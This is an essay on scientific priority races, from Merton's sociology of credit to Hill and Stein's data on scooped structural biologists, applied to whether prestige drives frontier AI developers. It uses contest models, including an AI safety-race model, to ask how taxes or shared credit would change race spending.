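# Scientific prestige and priority races as motives of AI researchers

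## Why scientists compete to be first

In science, priority is the credit for making a discovery first. Teams that work on the same result, each hoping for that credit, are in a priority race, and the team that publishes first has scooped the others. Scientists have run such races since at least the seventeenth century, over calculus, the structure of DNA and many results known only to specialists. The winner often earns no money from the result itself but gains prestige, meaning standing among peers and the public. People will work very hard for prestige even when no money follows.

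AI research offers commercial rewards as well as credit for being first. The few companies that build the most capable general AI models, called frontier developers, compete for customers and investors as other companies do. But many of their researchers trained in universities, where being first is a large part of what people work for. If the wish for credit causes some of the speed of AI development, a policy that only affects profits will leave that cause in place. Most current writing on why scientists care about being first goes back to Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), a sociologist at Columbia University.

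### Merton's puzzle

In 1957 Merton gave his presidential address to the American Sociological Society on quarrels over priority, or who made a discovery first. He pointed out that scientists, including some of the greatest in history, fight over priority even though they profess modesty and describe themselves as servants of a truth that is the same whoever finds it.

Isaac Newton is the standard example of a scientist competing for priority. He and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented the calculus, and Newton fought to be recognised as the first. Merton (1970) reported in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* that Newton's manuscripts include at least twelve versions of his defence. As president of the Royal Society, Newton appointed a committee to judge between Leibniz and himself, packed it with his own supporters and directed its work. In his anonymous preface to the second published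 report on the affair, he cited the legal maxim that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

Charles Darwin cared about being first and was ashamed of it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for some twenty years without publishing. Darwin complained to the geologist Charles Lyell that it seemed hard to lose "my priority of many years' standing". A few days later he wrote again to say that it was miserable of him to care about priority at all.

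### What a scientist gets to keep

Merton thought vanity could not fully explain disputes over priority, for two reasons. First, some of the people who pressed their claims were not vain. Henry Cavendish and James Watt were both reserved men who seldom asserted themselves elsewhere, yet they ended up in a dispute over who first showed that water is a compound. Second, in many disputes the discoverers kept quiet while friends or detached colleagues argued for them. These bystanders had almost nothing to gain, but they were as angry as people are when somebody breaks a rule, which suggests that scientists share a rule about who should get credit.

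Merton's account of the rule starts from what science is for. Its goal is to add to certified knowledge, and only something new adds to it, so scientists praise originality above nearly everything else. The next step concerns ownership. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold each other to:

- universalism: judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it;
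- "communism", in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to the whole community;
- disinterestedness;
- organised scepticism.

Scientists compete to be first mainly because scientific findings are owned in common. Once Robert Boyle had published his law of gases, anybody could use it, and neither Boyle nor his heirs could charge for its use or forbid it. He kept only his name on it. In Merton's words, the scientist's claim to intellectual property "is limited to that of recognition and esteem".

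Together, these two steps make the quarrels over priority understandable. Scientists are recognized for originality, and by that standard the person who comes second has added little. Since recognition is the only thing either scientist could have owned, the one who loses priority loses that property. Economists have since measured what scooped teams lose and found the loss real but far from total. Merton called concern with priority a "normal" response to these rules. Nations join in for the same reason, as the English and the Germans did over the calculus.

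Scientists also rely on recognition to learn whether their work is any good, since few of them know for certain. T. H. Huxley, elected to the Royal Society at 26, wrote in his diary that honours were useful only as a cure for fits of self-doubt. Merton added that scientists have mixed motives, including the joy of discovery. He thought this joy and the wish for credit came from the same source, since the happier people are about a discovery, the more it hurts to hear that it belongs to somebody else.

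Merton argued that scientists are embarrassed by priority disputes because they learn two conflicting norms, to be original and claim credit for their discoveries, and to be humble and serve knowledge selflessly. Darwin's letters to Lyell show him trying to follow both within the same week. Merton also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that when a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority, readers can expect to find the subject in a priority dispute a few pages later. His example was the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, whose biographer says he never thought of claiming priority but, about thirty pages later, describes him insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre.

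Scientists are trained to be modest, so they will understate how much they want credit, and their own accounts of their motives are a poor guide. Their behavior is better evidence, and for four centuries they have gone to great trouble to establish the dates of their discoveries.

### How to prove you were first

A seventeenth-century scientist who published a half-finished discovery would secure the credit but might help a rival finish it sooner, while one who kept quiet risked losing the credit. One solution was to publish the discovery as an anagram. In 1610 Galileo saw something odd about Saturn through a telescope too weak to show the rings. He sent out a jumble of letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence saying that the highest planet was triple. Robert Hooke did the same in 1676 with his law of springs and printed the solution two years later. Rivals could learn nothing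 useful from the jumbled letters, but the author could later unscramble them to prove that he had known the answer on the earlier date.

Scientists also used sealed notes to establish priority. A scientist left an envelope with an academy, which recorded the date and opened it only if a dispute arose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener knew he was racing a Frenchman, Georges Bouligand, in potential theory, and hurried a short note to the French Academy. Bouligand's sealed envelope had arrived the day before, and Wiener called the race a dead heat.

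Scientific journals developed partly because of this worry. Boyle feared what he called "philosophical robbery", the theft of ideas from manuscripts he had shown around. Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* from its start in 1665, promised to print his and others' work quickly, so that their claims would be on record before anyone could steal them. Merton thought Oldenburg had persuaded secretive people to publish by offering them priority in exchange. Many scientists now post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, often partly to establish the date of their work.

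All of these devices affect when scientists publish a result, but not necessarily when they find it. A scientist who fears a rival may publish a week earlier without having worked any faster.

### The same discovery, several times over

All of this matters because rivals are common. Multiple discovery, where two or more people or teams find the same result independently, is well documented. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote of thousands on record. People also noticed the pattern itself independently. Merton's list of those who did includes Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, and he traced elements of the idea back to Francis Bacon.

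Merton went further than the list-makers. In a 1961 paper he reversed the usual view by arguing that simultaneous discoveries, or "multiples", are the normal case and lone discoveries the exception. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like the work of one person. Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and other people made them again after his death. By Merton's count, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, and it took 30 other people to contribute what he had. On this view, a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists, but others would have done most of that work anyway.

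As stated, the claim is close to irrefutable. If only one person made a discovery, Merton can say that others would have made it had they not read about it first. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the phrase and objects to a purely sociological explanation. In mathematics, at least, one can examine how clever individuals found particular theorems, case by case.

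A weaker claim, that multiples are common among important discoveries, is testable. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested it on a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used a measure called the disruption index, which asks whether later papers cite a given paper alone or together with the older work it built on:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ counts those that cite both, and $N_k$ counts those that cite only the references. A high score means the paper has largely displaced its predecessors in later citations. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and grouped those that had displaced the same predecessor. For instance, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within about a year of each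 other.

Their result supports Merton's main point but corrects his mathematics. Merton modeled multiples by assuming that many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. The number who succeed would then follow a Poisson distribution, in which large clusters are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found many more large clusters than this model predicts, and also found them in Merton's own 264 cases and in a set of 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. So discoverers crowd onto the same problems rather than working independently. Racing would produce that pattern, but so would many scientists reading the same good hint at once.

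Two papers that replace the same predecessor may not report the same discovery, and "independent" is a generous description of another of the examples, the double helix, because James Watson and Francis Crick drew on Rosalind Franklin's data. The index is also sensitive to single citations. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that when one of two twin papers cites the other, that citation alone can swing the score from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of −1. They built a different measure and looked at the ten papers where it disagreed most with the index. All ten involved either simultaneous discovery or one discovery spread over two papers. This flaw hides multiple discoveries without creating false ones, so if anything the index undercounts them. It therefore seems safe to say that multiple discoveries are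 common, but the claim that all discoveries are multiple remains unproven.

If several scientists are usually close to an important result, one who slows down has good reason to expect that another will reach it first.

### Who gets the credit in a tie

Credit does not always go to whoever was first. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same work. He named the pattern after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. He drew mainly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who reported the pattern in papers written jointly with less famous people and in discoveries that several scientists made independently. One physicist said that when he was young, others got the credit for things he had also worked out, and that now that he was famous,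 he suspected he was getting credit for other people's work.

The laureates had no obvious reason to invent this unfairness, since it favoured them. In a survey of physicists, Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 and physicists with no awards a score of 17, but this is less convincing than the laureates' testimony because people who win prizes may have done work more worth knowing about. An accident involving Lord Rayleigh is closer to an experiment. His name was missing from a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association rejected the paper as the work of a crank. When the committee learned that he had written it, they found merit in the paper.

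Prizes are also limited in number. The French Academy has only forty seats, and Merton said that those left out, such as Descartes, Molière and Proust, occupied "the 41st chair". Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up the periodic table, similarly never won a Nobel Prize. Merton noted that honoured scientists get better facilities for further work, but that colleagues then expect more of them, so they get little rest. Prestige is therefore hard to separate from material reward, because a scientist may race for a prize for its own sake or for the laboratory that comes with it.

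### Is the racing new?

In 1968 Watson published *The Double Helix*, his memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure. It describes a race against the chemist Linus Pauling, an open ambition to win a Nobel Prize, and a toast Watson and Crick drank to Pauling's failure. Several reviewers thought it portrayed a new kind of scientist, produced by a crowded and competitive age.

Merton replied that the reviewers had not looked at earlier centuries. Watson seemed to him almost magnanimous compared with Newton and his committee. Galileo had accused rivals in print of trying "to rob me of that glory which was mine". After lightning killed the physicist Georg Richmann, the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled its general meeting. Mikhail Lomonosov asked to present his paper on electricity anyway, in case it lost its novelty, and the Academy's president arranged a special meeting for him.

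Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries and noted which had led to serious conflict. Conflict followed 92 per cent of the 36 discoveries made before 1700. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century and stayed near that level until 1850, then fell to 59 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth century and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought this was because scientists had learned to expect multiple discoveries, and so were slower to assume that a rival had stolen their work.

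The early figure is probably too high, because simultaneous discoveries in the seventeenth century were less likely to be recorded if nobody quarrelled over them. A fall in quarrels also doesn't necessarily mean that scientists race less, since Watson and Pauling raced hard without a long public dispute afterwards. Still, the figures give no support to the idea that modern funding and prizes created the competition.

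### Is there a fact about who was first?

A more awkward objection to the idea of being "first" comes from Gross (1998), who argued in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?* that a discovery is a judgement a community makes in retrospect, by reading papers according to its own working rules, rather than an event in history. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan, on whose work Gross drew, had taken a similar view. If they are right, there is no moment of discovery for anyone to reach first, and the community decides only afterwards what counts as winning a priority race.

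Gross's case was the long contest between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over TRF, a hormone the brain uses to control the thyroid through the pituitary gland. Both later received the Nobel Prize. The older case of oxygen shows the difficulty better. Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas first and Joseph Priestley published first, but Priestley thought it was ordinary air with something removed. Antoine Lavoisier understood it better than either but still got parts of it wrong. Dates alone can't settle which of them discovered oxygen, because the answer also depends on how much a discoverer must understand.

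The philosopher Alan Musgrave and the historian Thomas Kuhn both argued that nobody can date discoveries precisely or assign them to a person. In *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, Hudson (2001) accepted that this is difficult but not that it is impossible. He replied that Musgrave and Kuhn had no account of how well a discoverer must understand the thing discovered, and he tried to supply one that would allow discoveries to be dated.

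Kuhn himself had distinguished two kinds of discovery, and Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, found that 53 years of Nobel-winning discoveries in physics fit the distinction. In the first kind, scientists stumble on something and only later work out what it is, as with oxygen. In the second, they find something a theory had predicted, as with the Higgs boson. Gross's objection applies to the first kind. When everyone has agreed beforehand what would count as success, the judges have much less left to decide. A famous mathematical conjecture is an extreme example, because it is stated exactly before anyone proves it.

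The objection weakens Merton's account less than it seems to, because he was explaining why scientists behave as they do, and they will race just as hard for a favourable judgement as for a fact. But it does change how to read a claim of priority. Such a claim depends partly on facts, namely submission and publication dates, and partly on somebody's view of what the result was.

### The companies

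The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco and later added a commercial business, with Microsoft as its main early backer. DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023, and funds most of DeepMind's work from its own earnings. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its investors include Amazon and Google. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, so OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from investors as well as on selling access to their models.

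These companies do not follow Merton's norm of common ownership. They can keep a method secret or patent it, and they sell access to models whose inner workings they do not publish. But their researchers mostly come from universities, where the norm holds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a 2024 Nobel Prize, has a doctorate in neuroscience from University College London. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, studied physics and biology at Princeton, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins. Many such researchers also hold shares in the company they work for. Releasing a result before a rival does can bring them scientific credit and raise the value of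 their shares, so their hurry alone does not show which of the two motivated them.

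## What it would mean for prestige to set the pace

If prestige sets the pace of AI, then giving frontier developers less credit for being first, but the same money, would slow them down. Nobody can test this on a whole industry, but some smaller pieces of evidence are relevant. They are easy to misread because "pace" has several meanings and some of what looks like a desire for prestige is a desire for money.

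### Three kinds of pace

Pace can refer to research effort (the people, hours and computing that go into finding better methods), model training (how soon a developer trains a more capable model and how big a training run it pays for), or the timing of announcements (when a developer makes a result or model public). More research effort usually leads to earlier training and announcements, but a developer can also keep a finished model to itself for months or rush out a result it already has.

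During the race for new superconductors in the 1980s, scientists at Bellcore, a telephone research company, had somebody drive their manuscript to the journal *Physical Review Letters* instead of sending it by overnight delivery. Stephan and Levin (1996), in *Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in Science*, rightly cite this as a sign of how much priority matters to scientists. But the drive brought the announcement forward by a day at most, and it didn't speed up the research.

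The race to sequence the human genome increased the research effort. Carraro, Pomè and Siniscalco (2001), in *Science vs. Profit in Research*, write that the publicly funded Human Genome Project expected to finish in about 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter's new company, Celera, announced that it would finish in 2001 on a tenth of the public budget. The public project then doubled and redoubled its effort and adopted some of Venter's ideas. Bill Clinton and Tony Blair presented the result in June 2000 beside the leaders of both teams, eight months before either team published. According to Carraro and colleagues, the two politicians wanted the scientists to look like equals.

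The genome race also shows that a single race can have several motives. Celera's investors hoped for profit. The public project gave its data away and had no profit to gain, but it sped up too, partly to stay competitive and partly to keep the genome free for everyone to use.

An earlier date can be a sign of less research. In *The Economics of Science*, Stein describes a model in which scientists choose how long to work on a project. Each extra month improves the work but raises the risk that a rival will scoop them. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists finish them sooner and do them less well. Svante Pääbo, who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, complained in his memoir that a team doing every analysis needed for the full story may find that somebody else has published first.

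### How prestige could make people hurry

Some researchers enjoy recognition for its own sake. Darwin said that "the ambition to be esteemed by my fellow naturalists" had helped his love of science along. Such a person would want the credit even if it never brought any money.

Recognition also advances careers. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, lists what scientists can get by being first: the esteem of colleagues, better access to research resources, promotion with a higher salary, positions of authority, and prizes. Salary is a financial reward and esteem is not, but research resources are harder to classify. A larger computing budget doesn't make a researcher richer, though in a company someone had to expect a return before paying for the computers.

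Companies use prestige to win staff, customers and investors. Stephan and Levin cite the economist Richard Nelson on how a laboratory's reputation affects its ability to hire scientists, and earlier work by Stephan on publications as a signal to capital markets. For the company, this prestige is a form of advertising, worth about as much as the business it brings in.

Only the enjoyment of recognition is clearly independent of money. A policy that made AI less profitable would weaken a company's reason to seek prestige. It would also weaken some of the career reasons, since a less profitable company can offer fewer large salaries and computing budgets. It would not reduce the pleasure of having been first. Asking researchers which motive drives them reveals little. When Henry Rosovsky, a former dean at Harvard, asked one of the university's most eminent scientists for the source of his inspiration,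 the scientist answered "Money and flattery" without saying how much each mattered.

### Why there is no second prize

In the 1980s, economists took up Merton's account of priority. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, treated reputation as a reward system and asked what it leads people to do. David's later primer explains the reasoning step by step.

An employer can see whether a scientist turns up at the laboratory, but not how well the scientist is thinking, so the employer has to reward results. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, but a repeated finding adds little, as Merton had said, so rewards go to whoever was first. Living on such rewards alone would be too risky, so universities also pay a fixed salary, usually tied to teaching. Rewarding whoever is first makes scientists publish as well as work hard, which is the bargain Merton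 saw in Oldenburg's journal.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether such a rule produces the right research. They suggested that one practical reason losers get nothing is that, once somebody has won, it is often impossible to discover how far behind the others were. In their model, two teams each choose a project, society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. Which team succeeds therefore matters a great deal to the teams but not to society, and this leads to three distortions.

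- **Too much spending.** If one team has already invested heavily, heavy spending by its rival adds little for society. The rival spends anyway, because it wants to win.
- **Too much risk.** Suppose that one team's result will have a quality somewhere between 4 and 5. The other team can choose a project with the same range, or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6 and has the same average. The riskier project can beat even the rival's best result. It loses more often when the rival does badly, but those are the cases where winning is worth least.
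- **Too much similarity.** A team that tries an unusual approach makes it more likely that at least one team will succeed. It gets no reward for that, so teams stay too close together.

The last of these would help explain why Li and colleagues found discoverers crowded onto the same problems. Dasgupta and Maskin did not conclude that competition produces too much research overall, since the distortions pull in different directions. They also assumed that the winner collects the result's full value to society. Real winners seldom do, and a winner who collects only a small part may well do too little research.

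The argument holds whatever the prize is. Dasgupta and Maskin wrote that "in science priority is the prize", but they used the same equations for patents and for a firm that reaches the market first. Researchers who overspend, gamble and crowd onto the same problems may be after money, credit or both. So when frontier developers do these things, as competitors in many industries do, we can infer that they value winning highly, but not why.

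The two kinds of prize do differ in whether they encourage secrecy. The physicist John Ziman, whom Stephan and Levin quote, compared the alchemist, who kept his secret in order to hoard gold, with the scientist, who publishes it for "a million pennies of recognition". Frontier developers keep their methods secret to protect sales, while their researchers want colleagues elsewhere to know what they have done.

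Profit clearly affects research. Stein (2024), in *Incentives in Science*, cites studies in which drug companies changed what they developed as populations aged and as the effective length of patent protection varied. The size of the additional effect of scientific credit is still unsettled.

### Racing to be first with AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*.

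Each team in this model values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *qe* to it, because the AI works with probability *q* and the team then gains *e*. Against this, the team has added *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

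$$q = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

and teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. With four teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is a quarter and the chance of disaster 75 per cent. Halving *e* lowers that chance to 50 per cent.

The model leaves open why a team would mind a rival's success. The team might mind losing sales or credit, or fear what the rival would do with the AI. A team that cared only about being first would have *e* = 1, and so would a team that cared only about profit in a winner-take-all market.

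The choice of remedy depends a good deal on why developers are racing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. An agreement to split the profits would reduce enmity between companies that wanted money, but it would do little for two chief executives who each wanted to be remembered as the one who got there first.

In the same model, the race is always safest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second, so it takes more risk when that lead is narrow. Teams that publish results for credit also show their rivals how close the race is. The wish for credit could therefore add to the danger in this model even if it did not make any team more hostile. But the model doesn't include dates or budgets, so it can't show whether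 prestige makes anyone work faster.

### A prize made of profit and prestige

A standard model of contests does include spending. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls the version due to the economist Gordon Tullock "arguably the most popular one" among winner-takes-all models. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of everything that the labs spend:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

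Let the winner receive a profit *Π* and prestige *P*, where *P* is the sum of money that the lab would accept in place of the prestige. A lab keeps spending until its last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize. If the other labs together spend *Y*, one more dollar raises a lab's chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². When all the labs are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives what each lab spends:

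$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,(\Pi + P)$$

Corchón derives a more general version in *The theory of contests* and notes that other economists have justified formulas of this type for patent races and innovation tournaments.

The numbers in this example are invented. Four labs compete for a prize of 100, made up of 80 in profit and prestige worth 20. Each lab spends 3/16 of the prize, or 18.75. The prestige share *s*, the fraction of the prize that is prestige, is 0.2.

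If the government taxes the winner's profit at 50 per cent, with no deduction for race spending, the profit is worth 40 after tax and the prestige is still worth 20. Each lab then spends 3/16 of 60, or 11.25, which is 40 per cent less than before. If the profit had been 20 and the prestige 80, the same tax would have lowered spending by only 10 per cent. In general, a tax at rate *t* lowers spending by the fraction *t*(1 − *s*), because the tax applies only to the monetary part of the prize. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of labs or on how much luck affects who wins, since a larger role for luck lowers spending before and after the tax in the same proportion.

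A deduction changes the answer completely. If labs can set all their spending against tax, every dollar of research costs them 50 cents. Each lab then spends

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\left(\Pi + \frac{P}{1-t}\right)$$

which comes to 22.5 in the first example, more than the labs spent with no tax at all.

| Profit and prestige | No tax | 50% tax, no deduction | 50% tax, full deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
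| 100 and 0 | 18.75 | 9.38 | 18.75 |
| 80 and 20 | 18.75 | 11.25 | 22.50 |
| 20 and 80 | 18.75 | 16.88 | 33.75 |

For a lab that wants only profit, the tax with a deduction halves both the prize and the cost of competing, so the lab spends as much as before. *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) works out more generally when taxes on contests fail to reduce effort. Prestige is different because the government takes none of it, while the deduction makes it cheaper to pursue. In the example with prestige of 20, each lab gives up 11.25 of its own money with or without the deduction, but with the deduction the government contributes another 11.25 by lowering the lab's tax bill.

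Losers of the race can deduct their full research spending only if they have other taxable income, which a young company may not have. But taxes on company profits commonly allow some deduction for research, so taxing AI profits in the usual way could slow the race very little, or speed it up.

The formula also applies to policies on scientific credit. If the labs agreed to share the credit, and this halved the value of prestige to the winner, spending would fall by 10 per cent in the first example and 40 per cent in the second.

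### Where the formula breaks down

Real labs have limited budgets. If each of the four labs could raise only 10, they would all spend 10 both before and after the tax, because they would want to spend more in either case. A developer that already uses all the computing power it can buy may want prestige very badly and still be unable to train a model sooner.

Labs also differ in how much they value prestige. If two labs each stand to gain a profit of 50 from winning and neither cares about prestige, each spends 12.5. If one of them also values the prestige at 50, it spends 22.2, and the other drops to 11.1 because its chances are worse. Total spending rises by a third.

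Differences in cost also matter. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) models two firms with different costs that compete on several technologies at once. As the gap widens, an organiser who wants the most effort should keep or raise the number of technologies the stronger firm must win on to collect the full prize. Nobody adjusts scientific fame this way to keep a race close.

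A harder problem is that prestige may bring in profit. If half of the 20 attributed to prestige in the first example is valuable only because it attracts customers, the true prestige share is 0.1, and a tax without a deduction lowers spending by 45 per cent instead of 40. If all of the 20 is valuable only for that reason, the prestige share is zero.

The formula also treats a lab as one person with one set of wishes. In a company, the people who most want the credit may not be the ones who decide what to spend. Researchers' desire for recognition can still speed up research under a chief executive who cares only about money, because people who want recognition may accept lower pay. If that made each unit of research 10 per cent cheaper, a lab that spent the same 18.75 would get about 11 per cent more research.

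Lastly, the formula gives the amount of spending, not how long the research takes. Doubling the spending rarely halves that time, and the model doesn't cover when a lab announces its findings.

### What the evidence has to supply

Evidence about the following quantities would make it possible to estimate the prestige share and what it does to each kind of pace.

- How much more credit does the winner get than the team that comes second? Only the difference gives anyone a reason to race, so a generous reward for second place makes *P* smaller.
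- What is the credit worth in money? The pay discount, meaning the pay that researchers forgo to take a job with more recognition or freedom to publish, puts a price on it.
- How does research effort change when only the money changes, or only the honour? Studies of how inventors respond to taxes are one source.
- How far do races move the dates of announcements, and how far the work behind them?
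- How much of a company's prestige comes back to it as profit? If the answer is nearly all of it, a large value for *P* would mean very little.
- Could the labs do more research if they wanted to, or have they reached the limit of their money, staff and computing?

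## Measuring what being first is worth

The value of being first depends on how much credit the second team gets, and second teams are hard to find. Many give up without publishing when a rival publishes first. Those that do publish have often asked a slightly different question, so readers may cite the two papers for different reasons. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) found a field where neither problem is serious.

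### How a data bank reveals a race

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A project takes months or years and has one right answer.

Journals require a team to put its structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish the paper, and the bank records two dates. The deposit date is when the team uploads the structure, which stays hidden from everyone else, including the journal's reviewers. The release date is when the bank makes the structure public, usually two to six months later and normally when the paper appears. If no paper appears within a year, the bank releases the structure anyway, so its public records include abandoned projects too.

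Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, and the second team deposited its structure before the first team's came out. The losing team must therefore have finished its work without seeing the winner's. There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

One race was to determine the structure of an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam, bound to the protein it works with. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure in the Protein Data Bank on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. The bank released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. *Science* published the Irvine paper, which received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper appeared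 in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

Comparing the two teams in each race would be misleading if the better team usually won, since its paper would get more citations anyway. Winners were slightly more likely to come from North America and from highly ranked universities. But based on the teams' records alone, winners would have been expected to get only about 6 per cent more citations, and adjusting for differences between the teams barely changed the results.

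### What the second team loses

Scooped teams lost less than the usual talk of winner-takes-all suggests. About 88 per cent of winning projects led to a published paper, and the rate for losing projects was 2.6 percentage points lower. Losing also cut the chance of getting into one of the ten leading journals from 32 per cent to 26. Over five years the scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or about 44 of every 100 citations to the two papers.

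Most of the gap comes from journal editors and reviewers. When both teams published in ranked journals, the scooped paper had 16 per cent fewer citations, but the difference shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. This may understate how much readers care about priority, because a scooped paper that still gets into a good journal may be unusually good. Scooped papers sometimes appeared in journals like *Nature* and *Science*, but 90 per cent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out. One publisher would share its submission dates only anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it printed scooped papers.

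Losing papers published within a month of the winner received as many citations as the winner. Those published about eight months behind it received half as many, though some of the slower teams may have had weaker papers to begin with. A structural biologist who saved a day by driving a manuscript to the journal, as the Bellcore physicists did, could expect almost no extra citations for it.

These races also show the size of Merton's Matthew effect. When two teams of similar reputation raced, the winner received about 55 per cent of the citations. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent, less than the loser. The obscure team still had as much reason to hurry as anyone else, because finishing first was worth 10 or 11 percentage points whatever the teams' reputations. Had it lost, it would have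 received only 35 per cent.

Losing a race hurt early-career scientists more. Over the next five years, scientists who had lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work, and those within seven years of their first publication received 34 per cent fewer. The early-career scientists were also 12 per cent less likely to publish again in the life sciences. Scientists who stayed in the field published about as many papers as before. After ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to say much about.

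Teams that learned of a rival's success earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, seldom rushed out what they had. They took 1.4 years longer than teams that learned later, but losing also pushed them towards new work, and they added more structures to the paper and wrote more about what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their papers received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winner's.

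### What scientists think they would lose

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and to say how likely a rival was to publish first and what would happen if one did. The middle column of the table covers the real races most like this scenario, those in which the loser found out early and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

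| | All projects or races | Most similar races | Scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the loser still publishes | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loser's citations, compared with the winner's | 21% fewer | 13.5% fewer | 59% fewer |

The errors compound when the chance of losing is multiplied by the size of the loss. The scientists' estimates imply an expected loss to rivals of about 16 per cent of their citations on such a project, compared with about 1 per cent based on the most similar races.

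Scientists must decide how fast to work before they know whether they have a rival, so they can act only on what they expect. In the contest formula, spending depends on the gap between first and second place. If the winner gets 100 citations, a team that believes the gap is 59 would spend nearly three times as much as it would if it knew the true gap of 21. Experience may not correct the mistake, because a team that loses never sees what it would have received for winning. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), his business school's magazine.

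Some of this pessimism may come from the survey. Only 9 per cent of the scientists who received it replied, and the worried ones may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of rivals whose papers would overlap with theirs in ways the data bank can't detect.

The 21 per cent figure is probably also a low estimate of what priority is worth because it counts only citations, which both teams can receive. A scientist who mainly wants to be the discoverer loses that by coming second, however many people cite the paper.

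Fear of being scooped is also old and widespread. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported in 1974 that nearly two-thirds of scientists had been beaten to a result at least once, and that a third were moderately to very worried about it happening in their current work. Most scientists can be scooped at some point even if the risk on each project is low. If the risk is 3 per cent per paper, a scientist who writes 36 papers has a two-in-three chance of being scooped at least once.

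### Whether the fear makes anyone faster

In their second paper, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked what this competition does to the work. They started from the model that Stein had described, where the expected reward for working on a project for a time *m* is

$$e^{-rm}\,V\,Q(m)\,\bigl[\,w\,a + (1-w)\,b\,\bigr]$$

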